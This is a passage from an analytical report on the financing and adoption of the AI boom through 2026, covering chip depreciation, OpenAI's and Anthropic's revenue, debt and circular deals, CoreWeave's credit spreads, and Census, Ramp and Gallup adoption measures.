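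Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, made this a public issue in November 2025. On X, he accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by overestimating how long their chips will stay useful, given that Nvidia releases better ones every two or three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

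Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they use them for that long. It added that chips it released in 2020 were still in heavy use and profitable. At the start of 2025, one hyperscaler, Amazon, cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while another, Meta, lengthened its assumption to five and a half.

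Nvidia is probably right that most chips can run for six years, but their owners also need them to earn enough. A newer chip that does three times the work on the same electricity lowers the price anyone will pay for the old one, so an old chip may stay busy while earning much less than its owner planned. Chips from 2020 are still in use, but that is weak evidence that old chips will keep earning enough, because a shortage has kept them in use. In a glut, owners would switch off the oldest chips first. The rental price of a three-year-old chip, tracked over several years, would be much better evidence than the accounting rules or the date of Nvidia's next product.

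The first calculation also overstated the required revenue in one way, by assuming that the buildings last only as long as the chips. If 35 percent of the $700 billion goes to data centers that last 20 years, roughly in line with Alphabet's figures, the required revenue falls from $308 billion to $248 billion with five-year chips, and from $469 billion to $353 billion with three-year chips. Even $248 billion is almost twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

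### Sequoia's question

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, popularized the comparison. In *AI's $200B Question* (September 2023), he started with Nvidia's sales of AI chips, which were on track to reach $50 billion a year. He doubled this because chips account for only about half the cost of owning and running a data center. He then doubled it again to give the companies using the chips a 50 percent margin, which put the revenue needed at $200 billion. By June 2024 the Nvidia figure was $150 billion, and the same calculation gave $600 billion, which he used in the title of a second essay, *AI's $600B Question*. OpenAI's revenue was then $3.4 billion a year.

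Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $68.1 billion in early 2026, equivalent to $272 billion a year. By Cahn's method, the industry therefore needs about $1.1 trillion a year in AI revenue, though this figure is slightly too high because Nvidia also sells chips for other purposes. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was less than 1 percent of the $600 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about 12 percent of the $1.1 trillion. AI revenue has grown much faster than the amount the industry needs, but the gap in dollars has also become much wider.

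Cahn's total is the revenue that a year's worth of chips must bring in over their lifetime, while the $308 billion is what one year's investment must bring in each year. His total is comparable to one year's revenue only if companies keep buying chips at the same rate. If they invested $700 billion every year in assets that lasted five years, five years' worth of equipment would be in use at any time, and it would have to bring in five times $308 billion, or $1.54 trillion a year. The AI industry therefore needs hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue to pay for what it built in 2026, and well over a trillion to keep building at that pace.

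### OpenAI's flat autumn

On December 4, 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's internal target, which implies a target of about $62 billion. The sources attributed the stagnation to customers being unimpressed by OpenAI's newest model, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

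OpenAI's revenue stalled abruptly after growing by 50 percent between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. After two flat months, it was still two and a half times as high as at the end of 2025. OpenAI responded that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. The second point does little to address the stall, which began after that quarter ended.

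OpenAI can afford a few bad months. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, but a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion, which would last almost three years at that rate. A longer stall would be much more serious because its spending plans assume rapid growth.

The figure is rough. Some companies annualize a quarter's or a single day's revenue instead of a month's, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Landymore writes that the figure combines revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products over a year. A change in that projection could change the total even if customers paid the same amount. Two months is also a short time, even for a company that had been growing this quickly.

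Anthropic's revenue was still growing. It rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to nearly $17 billion in the third, which was more than the $16.3 billion it earned in the whole first half of the year (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). The $81 billion annualized figure for the end of October is $6.75 billion a month, up from an average of about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter.

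But Anthropic's quarterly growth had slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, largely because of expensive short-term computing and $2 billion of charges for an employee donation program. It has committed to spend $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, mostly on computing. That is more than $100 billion a year, so Anthropic too needs much more revenue than it has now.

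### Lost customers or weak demand

If OpenAI has lost customers to its competitors, their revenue should be rising. The technology analyst Luke Lango made this argument in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, saying that demand had probably shifted rather than collapsed because Anthropic's growth was still healthy. Forlini cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, showing that Google's latest model was also gaining market share.

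This is the more likely explanation, but the evidence for it doesn't cover the whole stall. The cloud companies' figures end in September, before the stall began, and Anthropic's end in October, halfway through it. Cloud revenue can also lag behind demand for AI, because AI companies sign long contracts and have to keep paying for computers even if their own customers leave. AWS had $578 billion of unfulfilled orders, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on Amazon's call with analysts. Those orders are good evidence of what AI companies and others expected to need when they signed, but much weaker evidence of what the final customers will pay for.

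Falling prices are a third possibility. Revenue is usage times price, so a company's sales can stall even as usage grows. Anthropic said that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, the amount of text and other data that the models processed grew almost 17-fold in a year, while spending by the 500 largest American companies grew almost sevenfold. These two figures cover different groups of customers, but they are consistent with quickly falling prices, which would help customers but hurt anyone who has to pay for a data center.

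| What to check | If OpenAI is losing share | If demand is weak overall | If prices are falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue of the main AI companies | Keeps growing | Stalls or falls | Grows slowly or stalls |
| Total usage across companies | Keeps growing | Stalls or falls | Grows fast |
| Spending by customers who leave OpenAI | Moves to a rival | Disappears | Falls even if they use AI more |
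| Short-term price of computing | Stays high | Falls as capacity sits idle | May stay high if usage grows enough |

Combined revenue is the most useful of these because customers who only switch supplier don't change the total. It should cover the same companies over the same months, including Google's sales of its own models, which Alphabet doesn't report separately from the rest of its cloud business. If OpenAI's revenue stays flat through the first quarter of 2027 while the others' revenue grows as it did in the third quarter of 2026, weak demand would be a poor explanation. If Anthropic's revenue stalls as well, and customers aren't just paying less for the same work, weak demand would become the best explanation.

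Even if OpenAI only lost market share, companies that built data centers specifically for it could be badly hurt. Kiplinger notes that Oracle signed a $300 billion data-center deal with OpenAI in 2025. If OpenAI can't pay, growth at Anthropic will help Oracle only if Anthropic or someone else wants to rent the same buildings at a similar price.

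## Checking who finances the boom and on what terms

Suppose two companies each build a $10 billion data center that turns out to be worth only $6 billion. One paid for it out of profits, so its shareholders lose $4 billion and the company carries on. The other put in $2 billion of its own money and borrowed $8 billion. Its shareholders lose their entire $2 billion, its lenders lose another $2 billion, and those lenders become warier of similar borrowers. If the lenders sell the data center for $6 billion, its new owner can charge lower rents than competitors that paid full price, which makes the competitors' debts harder to repay.

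*Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), by the economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, looked for this pattern in data from 17 countries over about 140 years. It counted a rise in share or house prices as a bubble if prices went well above trend and then fell by more than 15 percent within three years. Recessions after a bubble were deeper, and recoveries slower, when credit had grown quickly during it. Housing bubbles built on credit did the most damage. Since the definition requires a fall in prices, the study shows how bad a crash may be but not how likely one is. It also measured mainly bank lending, which provides only part of the money for AI.

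Minsky sorted borrowers by whether their income covers the whole debt, only the interest, or neither. His categories help us guess which AI companies would survive a bad year. Amazon is a "hedge" borrower, the safest kind, because although it now spends more than its operations bring in, it could repay its lenders by building less.

CoreWeave is harder to classify. It is the leading "neocloud", a newer type of company that buys Nvidia's chips, largely with borrowed money, and rents them out. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) reports that its third-quarter revenue rose 168 percent to $3.66 billion, but that it lost $709 million after interest charges of $846 million. Before interest, it made roughly $137 million, about a sixth of those charges. By that measure, CoreWeave is a "Ponzi" borrower in Minsky's sense, which doesn't imply fraud.

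"Speculative" may be a fairer label, because depreciation reduces CoreWeave's profits without using cash, and the company may have enough cash to cover its interest. But it still has to borrow to grow. In August it raised its forecast for this year's capital spending to $35–39 billion, about three times its expected revenue.

OpenAI has promised more to suppliers than it owes to lenders. *The economics of the AI boom* puts those promises at about $1.15 trillion over the next decade, including $350 billion to the chip designer Broadcom, $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. That averages $115 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's current annualized revenue. If OpenAI stopped paying a supplier that had borrowed to build for it, the supplier would be in much the same trouble as if OpenAI had defaulted on a loan.

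### From profits to borrowed money

The companies that spend the most on AI used to borrow less than other American companies, but this changed as their capital spending outgrew their free cash flow (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026, *Financing the AI boom*). Companies can also raise money by selling new shares, but the three economists, who work for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, consider this slow and costly for large building projects. Oracle still sold $20 billion of stock in the quarter that ended in August 2026.

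Hyperscalers have mostly sold bonds. They issued more than $100 billion of them in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Most mature after more than five years, which is reassuring because the companies won't have to refinance them in the first bad year.

Private credit has also grown quickly. It consists of loans that specialized investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers and usually hold until repayment. Aldasoro and his colleagues found that these funds' outstanding loans to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, nearly 8 percent of all private credit lending. They expect the total for AI companies to reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Their count covers every borrower that the data firm PitchBook classifies under AI, big data or cloud technology, so it probably includes many companies that have little to do with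 the data center boom.

The funds charge AI companies about the same as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate compared with 6.1. The BIS economists find this odd because share prices imply that AI companies will earn exceptional profits, while loan rates imply that the companies are about as risky as other private borrowers. The economists conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate the profits.

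Shareholders and lenders could both be right if AI companies had unusually good prospects and no more than ordinary risk. But if share prices reflect a modest chance of enormous profits, lenders are probably charging too little, because they earn the same interest however well a company does and lose money if it fails.

Some of the borrowing doesn't appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. Suppose a hyperscaler wants a $10 billion data center. It sets up a separate company with other investors. Together they put in $2 billion, and private lenders provide the other $8 billion. The hyperscaler owns a minority of the new company and signs a long lease on the data center, and the rent repays the lenders. Most of the $8 billion stays off the hyperscaler's books. The BIS calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing".

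The lenders' safety then depends on the lease. According to Fortune (2026), the BIS's annual report points out that such leases contain exit clauses. If a hyperscaler left early, the lenders could lose money on an empty building, unless the hyperscaler had also guaranteed the building's value. Outsiders can't tell who would bear the loss without reading the contracts, which companies rarely publish in full.

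In June, Morgan Stanley forecast that companies worldwide would issue more than $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Dallas Sun's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. Companies had issued nearly $236 billion by the end of May, according to *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026). That is about $47 billion a month, and reaching $570 billion would take about $48 billion a month for the rest of the year, so borrowing only had to continue at about the same pace to meet the forecast. The forecast total also combines safe debt, such as Alphabet's, with risky debt, such as CoreWeave's.

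### Following one dollar around a circular deal

Bloomberg Law's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) defines a circular deal as one in which a company invests in a business that then becomes a major customer. A third company often stands between the two. Here is what happens to one dollar that a chipmaker invests in an AI developer.

| Step | Where the money goes | What the companies report |
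|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chipmaker buys $1 of the developer's shares | The chipmaker reports an investment worth $1, with no expense |
| 2 | The developer pays a cloud company $1 for computing | The cloud company reports $1 of revenue |
| 3 | The cloud company spends 60 cents of it on chips | The chipmaker reports 60 cents of revenue |

The two suppliers have reported $1.60 of revenue, although nobody outside the circle has bought anything. If the chips cost 15 cents to make, the chipmaker reports a profit of 45 cents but has 55 cents less cash. The $1 difference between its profit and its change in cash is the value of the shares it now owns. If the developer later finds plenty of paying customers, those shares may be an excellent investment. If it doesn't, the chipmaker has given away the chips and another 40 cents.

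Debt can make the circle much bigger. Suppose the developer signs a contract to pay $1 a year for five years, and the cloud company borrows $3 against that contract to buy chips. The chipmaker has invested $1 and reported $3 of revenue. But the developer has money for only the first payment, and the cloud company's lenders are relying on the other four.

OpenAI has raised more than $170 billion by selling shares, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Those two investments total $80 billion, about 7 percent of what OpenAI has promised its suppliers, so suppliers' investments can pay for only a small part of the plan. OpenAI also has about $50 billion a year in revenue, mostly from customers outside this circle of investors and suppliers. Paulo Carvao, a Harvard researcher quoted in Asia Times, contrasts this with the late 1990s, when startups bought each other's advertising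 to make themselves look bigger. He says today's AI companies have real products and customers, though they are spending faster than they earn.

AI demand therefore seems at least partly real. The main danger is that suppliers' loans and investments make it look stronger and steadier than it is, which encourages companies to build for customers who can't pay without further financing.

### What happened to Lucent and Nortel

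Telecom equipment makers ran into this problem in 2001. By 2000 Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, about a quarter of its yearly revenue. Nortel had promised roughly $3 billion. The loans let young carriers buy equipment they couldn't otherwise afford, and the equipment makers counted the purchases as sales.

One of these carriers was Winstar, to which Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. A court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't yet need, so that Lucent could meet its revenue targets. The court ordered Lucent to give back about $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before the bankruptcy.

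Lucent lost about $16 billion in its 2001 financial year, and Nortel lost about $27 billion in 2001. Most of the losses came from collapsing sales and from businesses the two companies had bought at boom prices, and only a small part came from bad loans to customers. Vendor financing did more harm by hiding how weak the customers were, so the equipment makers kept expanding for too long. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nortel went bankrupt in 2009.

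### Nvidia's guarantee

Nvidia backs its customers in several ways. It owns shares in many of them, and Minevich notes that it has agreed to buy, through 2032, any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. Its largest promise is a guarantee for a data center campus in Ohio for OpenAI. In July, *Nvidia weighs $250 billion guarantee* (James, 2026) covered a report that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for the campus. Until then, Nvidia had disclosed a total of $3.5 billion in lease guarantees for partners. In August, it settled on a guarantee of up to $105 billion.

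Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains that Nvidia's guarantee covers the value of the data centers, whereas Minevich describes it as a guarantee of OpenAI's lease payments. A rent guarantee would require Nvidia to pay whenever OpenAI didn't, but under a guarantee of value it pays only if the buildings turn out to be worth less than an agreed amount. For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed $10 billion for a building worth $7 billion, it would owe $3 billion.

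This is safer for Nvidia than a rent guarantee, but perhaps not by much. The buildings would be most likely to lose value in a glut, when OpenAI might be struggling and other companies would be ordering fewer chips. Nvidia would then have to pay just as its own sales were falling.

By October 25, Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The most it could owe was $118 billion, and this exposure grows only as builders complete the projects. That is about 43 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue at its early-2026 rate, a considerably larger share than Lucent's promises were of its revenue. But Nvidia is also far more profitable than Lucent was, so it could absorb a bigger loss.

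### Reading the price of credit

Lenders lose money if a company defaults, so the interest rate they charge is a useful measure of how worried they are. A bond's payments are fixed, so its yield (the return to someone who buys it today) rises when its price falls. Bonds that CoreWeave issued in June 2026 yielded 9.675 percent at first and about 15 percent by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). In early November, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) put the yield on the company's 2032 bonds above 16 percent. A buyer at that yield would pay about 77 cents for each dollar CoreWeave has promised to repay.

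A bond's yield partly reflects general interest rates. When CoreWeave's bonds fell on October 14, an unexpectedly high inflation figure had just pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly above 5.3 percent (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*). The credit spread, which is the extra yield over a safe government bond, removes this effect, and for CoreWeave it was about 11 percentage points.

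Credit default swaps measure the same worry more directly. They work like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Traders quote the premium in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so insuring $1 million of debt at 1,200 basis points costs $120,000 a year. An analyst cited in *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) says a premium of 1,000 basis points or more generally signals distress.

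We can convert this premium into a rough chance of default:

yearly default rate = spread / (1 − R)

chance of default within T years = 1 − e^(−yearly default rate × T)

R is the share of their money that lenders recover after a default, and e is about 2.718. Under the first line, the premium should match the seller's average yearly loss. The second line takes into account that a company can default on a debt only once.

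With a spread of 12 percent (1,200 basis points) and the usual assumption that lenders recover 40 percent, the yearly default rate is 0.12 / 0.6, or 20 percent. This gives a 63 percent chance of default over five years. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reported the same 63 percent for October 15, up from about 30 percent a year earlier. However, it gave a spread of about 1,000 basis points, which would imply 57 percent. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes a report from the next day that put the spread at about 1,200 basis points, which is consistent with 63 percent. The spread reached a record 1,314 basis points on November 25.

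The result depends heavily on how much lenders would recover.

| Premium | If lenders recover 20 percent | If they recover 40 percent | If they recover 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 basis points | 46 percent | 57 percent | 71 percent |
| 1,200 basis points | 53 percent | 63 percent | 78 percent |
| 1,314 basis points | 56 percent | 67 percent | 81 percent |

CoreWeave's ordinary bondholders might recover less than 40 percent of what they are owed in a default, because the company has pledged many of its chips to other lenders. If so, the premium implies a lower chance of default than the headlines reported.

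Even with the right recovery rate, these percentages are usually too high. Companies tend to default in bad times, when insurers are losing money elsewhere, so insurers charge more than their average loss. Buyers may also accept a high price because CoreWeave's swaps are one of the few ways to protect against a wider AI crash. If the true default rate were 15 percent a year, insurers would lose an average of $90,000 a year for each $1 million they insured. They might still charge $120,000, which would imply a five-year default risk of 63 percent when the true risk was 53 percent.

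Nvidia is a clearer example. In early November, insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's, which suggests that Nvidia's premium was roughly 130 to 160 basis points. The formula turns that into at least a 10 percent chance that Nvidia will default within five years, which is hard to believe of such a profitable company. Hull, Predescu and White (2005) compared bond prices with default records and found that prices greatly overstated defaults among highly rated companies, but only modestly among the weakest. CoreWeave's figure is therefore probably closer to the truth than Nvidia's.

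### How much CoreWeave's trouble reveals

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff in October that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally". Management argued that the company's backlog of signed orders, then $104 billion, could cover its debts, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). The backlog has since grown to $132.5 billion, more than two and a half times CoreWeave's debt, which LSEG, a financial data company, puts at roughly $50 billion.

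This is good evidence of demand but weaker evidence that lenders will get their money back. CoreWeave receives the $132.5 billion only as it delivers the computing. To do so, it has to finish its data centers, pay for electricity and staff, and buy more chips, so it will spend much of the money before it can repay old loans.

High yields also do some damage themselves, because they make new borrowing more expensive. CoreWeave's third-quarter interest charges come to about $3.4 billion a year. If all $50 billion of its debt cost 16 percent, it would owe $8 billion a year in interest, about 60 percent of this year's expected revenue. It doesn't face that bill now, because its existing bonds keep their old rates. But it has to borrow more to grow, and paying 16 percent instead of 9 could make a seemingly safe company unsafe.

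Lenders are still lending to CoreWeave, though. At the end of November, banks were preparing to sell investors a $4.5 billion loan to the company at a yield of 7 to 7.5 percent, while its ordinary bonds due in 2031 yielded about 18 percent. CoreWeave was offering its chips and a contract with Meta as security for the loan, so these lenders could claim both if it defaulted. The difference in yield suggests that investors trust Meta to pay its bills much more than they trust CoreWeave. Secured loans also give holders of the ordinary bonds another reason to worry, because each one leaves less for them if CoreWeave defaults.

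This loan is a better test of the boom than another jump in the bond yield. In the telecom bust, carriers had to stop building because they couldn't get new loans at almost any interest rate. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, said in October that investors were still comfortable financing AI projects but wanted more compensation. If investors refuse even loans backed by chips and a Meta contract, many neoclouds will have to stop building. If the loan sells at close to the planned yield, the trouble is probably limited to the riskiest debt.

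### The fall in venture funding

Venture investors buy shares in young companies, so they can't force a company into bankruptcy as lenders can, but they can refuse to fund its next year of losses. Minevich, an investor who argues that the AI bubble is cracking, cites figures from a tracking website.

| Quarter of 2026 | Global AI funding | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $239.1 billion | |
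| Second | $153.1 billion | Down 36 percent |
| Third | $103.3 billion | Down 33 percent |

A few giant deals can dominate a quarter's funding total, so a fall of 57 percent in six months may be less alarming than it looks. Amazon and Nvidia put $80 billion into OpenAI, equal to a third of the first quarter's total. OpenAI didn't need to raise that much again by September, and without such a deal the total was bound to fall. The number of funding rounds, or the total without the ten largest, would show much better whether ordinary startups are finding it harder to raise money.

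Some companies are also turning to other sources of money. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and any money it raises that way won't count as venture funding. But going public was becoming harder for others. Phillips and Peck mention a string of delayed share offerings in October, including one by Firmus, an Australian data center operator that Nvidia backs. Venture investors usually get their money back when a company goes public or another company buys it, so if the delays continue, those investors will have less to put into new startups.

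### Warnings from central banks and the IMF

The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that a "sharp market correction" had become more likely, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *New reports add to concerns about potential AI bubble* (2025). It was worried mainly about high share prices. During 2026, official warnings focused more on debt.

In January, Aldasoro and his colleagues at the BIS called the risks to financial stability moderate. AI-related loans made up only about 5 percent of the average private credit fund's lending. Spending on data centers and chip factories was about 1 percent of American GDP, half the size of the increase in technology investment during the dot-com boom. But those spending figures end in mid-2025, and the hyperscalers have spent much more since then. The economists also found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier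 investment booms, and that it slowed most after the dot-com boom, which was relatively small.

In April, the International Monetary Fund warned that a long war in the Middle East could slow AI investment and hurt companies that rely on circular financing, according to The New Arab. It expected a modest effect on overall financial stability. By then, several large private credit managers, including Blackstone and Apollo, had limited how much investors could withdraw. Most private credit funds lock up investors' money for years, so withdrawals can't force them to sell loans in a hurry. But if investors are trying to leave, the funds will find it harder to raise money for new data centers.

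The BIS gave the strongest warning in its annual report in June, saying that disappointing returns could cause a sudden withdrawal of financing and a long slump in investment. It also warned that companies might have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. If such a company defaulted, its lenders would find that someone else also had a claim on the chips securing their loans.

The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) reported that a bust could disrupt credit on a scale comparable to 2008. That comparison seems too strong for today's debt. American households owed more than $10 trillion on their mortgages in 2008, and banks around the world held investments that depended on them. Companies would have to issue AI-related debt at this year's pace for almost two decades to reach that total. But banks also lend to the separate companies that own data centers,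 and nobody outside those deals can easily tell how much. A bust could therefore do more damage than the published debt figures suggest.

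## Measuring whether people and firms are using AI less

In the railway and telecom busts, share prices, financing and construction fell, but people kept using the networks. If people started using AI less, this boom would be ending more like the AI booms of the 1960s and 1980s, when funders and customers gave up on the technology itself. But slower growth is easy to mistake for falling use, and adoption of every technology slows once most of its eventual users have it.

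### Slower growth and falling use

The logistic curve is the simplest version of the S-curve of adoption:

growth per period = r × (1 − N/K)

Growth here is a percentage of current users. N is the number of current users, K is the number who will eventually join, and r is the growth rate when hardly anyone has joined. Suppose r is 40 percent and K is 1 billion.

| Current users | Growth in the next period | New users |
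|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 36 percent | 36 million |
| 500 million | 20 percent | 100 million |
| 900 million | 4 percent | 36 million |

By the time half of the eventual users have joined, growth has halved from 40 to 20 percent, and the number of new users per period has peaked. If everyone downloads the app once, when they join, downloads then fall by almost two-thirds while the number of users rises from 500 million to 900 million. Downloads can't show whether use is falling, because they count the people who join but not the people who leave.

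The curve is less useful for forecasting, because nobody knows K in advance. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million late that year, and 900 million in February 2026. By late July it had almost reached 1 billion, seven months later than OpenAI had planned (Darth Sahara, *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю*, 2026). A rough logistic fit to these figures gives a K of about 1.1 billion. But by early November ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier (ClawBeat, *OpenAI*, 2026). Students returning to class may explain some of the jump, but it would still have been wrong to conclude in July that ChatGPT was running out of new users.

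### What the main measures count

In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) warns that there is no single AI adoption rate. The main measures cover different people and define use differently.

| Measure | Population | What counts as use | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | US businesses with employees | Any use of AI in the past two weeks | The bureau has changed the question twice |
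| Ramp AI Index | Businesses that pay bills through Ramp | Any payment for AI that month | Ramp's customers aren't typical, and free tools don't count |
| Gallup's workplace survey | US employees | Using AI at work at least a few times a year | Someone who almost stops using AI still counts |
| Weekly users | Everyone with access to the product | At least one use in a week | One question counts as much as a week's work |
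| Subscription retention | People who started paying in the same month | Still paying some months later | It leaves out people who never pay |
| Tokens processed | All traffic to a model | The amount of text and other data | The same task can take very different amounts |

### The Census survey and its changing questions

The Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in six groups of 200,000, one group every two weeks, so each business gets the survey once every twelve weeks. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show large companies losing interest in AI. According to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, AI use among firms with at least 250 employees had slipped from about 14 percent in July to about 12 percent.

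That is a fall of a seventh, more than the tenth needed for a turn in use. But the fall also has to last twelve months with the survey question unchanged, and the bureau changed the question in November. Instead of asking whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", it now asked about "any of its business functions". A factory that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could now answer yes. The figure for all firms rose from about 10 percent (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*) to more than 17 percent, mostly because of the new wording.

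The dip was most likely a false alarm. As measured by the new question, AI use among large firms rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to almost 41 percent in October. But nobody can prove it was a false alarm, because the bureau stopped asking the original question.

Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the national readings since then. Use rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. It fell in five of the 23 two-week intervals, once by 1.4 points, but always returned to its previous high within six weeks. Growth also sped up, whereas we would expect it to slow if firms were losing interest. Use rose 2.2 points between November and early May, then 5.1 points over the next five months.

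In October 2026 the bureau changed the question again because an executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The first reading with the new name was 24.2 percent, slightly lower than before, and the next was 25.0 percent. More businesses also answered that they did not know whether they used it (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 2026). The effect on the main figure looks small, but it is safer to start a new series in October when looking for a turn in AI use.

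The Census figure also counts a shop with four employees the same as a bank with 100,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. If large firms cut back on AI while small ones kept adopting it, the headline figure could rise even as AI reached fewer workers.

Firms' plans may give an earlier warning than their current use. The bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. In late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21 percent were using it, according to TechInformed. Firms were much too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months but it grew by only 14 percent. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent expected to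 use AI soon, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Actual use had risen above that range by October.

### What companies pay for

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment, so it can see what its customers buy. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) put AI adoption at 50.4 percent in March, compared with 18.9 percent in the government's survey. Much of the gap probably comes from who Ramp's customers are. Ramp also counts a company as an adopter on the basis of a single employee's subscription.

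The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI barely rose between July and October, from 56 percent, as reported by TechInformed, to 56.8 percent, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. But the logistic curve predicts slower growth when more than half of customers are already paying.

Ramp's index has also produced false alarms. Mousicos (2025), in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off*, reported that adoption had leveled off after ten months of growth. Adoption was flat again that November, at 45 percent. In Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*, the company's economist asked whether the bubble was popping but declined to say it was. Four months later, adoption had passed 50 percent.

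Some adoption figures can't fall. JPMorganChase, for example, counts a small business as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service. It separately counts the businesses that are paying now, and only that count would show a decline.

Even the share of firms now paying for AI could stay the same while spending fell sharply. In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median firm in the top 1 percent spent about $10,200. Kharazian found that this top 1 percent provided 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic received from businesses in Ramp's data. If those firms cut their spending by a quarter, the two companies' revenue from all businesses in the data would fall by 20 percent, but the share of firms paying wouldn't change because they would all still be paying.

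That month, businesses spent 2.1 percent more on OpenAI's tokens (small pieces of text, often shorter than a word) and 0.5 percent more on Anthropic's. But the average price of a token had fallen by 21 percent in a month. If that price applied to both companies, customers bought roughly 28 percent more tokens for about 1 percent more money. Someone looking only at spending would conclude that use had stalled.

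Token counts have the opposite problem, because they can rise even if people ask for less. An agent that rereads a long document at every step uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question about it. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use drops sharply at weekends, as their other card spending does. This suggests that people still direct most of the work, though each request may now use many more tokens than it did a year ago.

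### Workers and subscribers

Gallup asks American employees how often they use AI in their jobs. In the second quarter of 2025, 40 percent used it at least a few times a year and 8 percent used it daily, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. By February 2026, those figures had risen to 50 percent and 13 percent, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). Daily use is the better figure for detecting a decline, because someone who went from using AI every day to every other month would still count toward the 50 percent. The February survey is too old to show what happened in the autumn. Some of these workers may also dislike AI and use it only because their employers expect them to.

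ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users in December 2026, compared with 50 million individual subscribers in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The December figure may also include business users, who numbered more than 9 million in February. If so, the number of paying users grew by about 70 percent rather than doubling.

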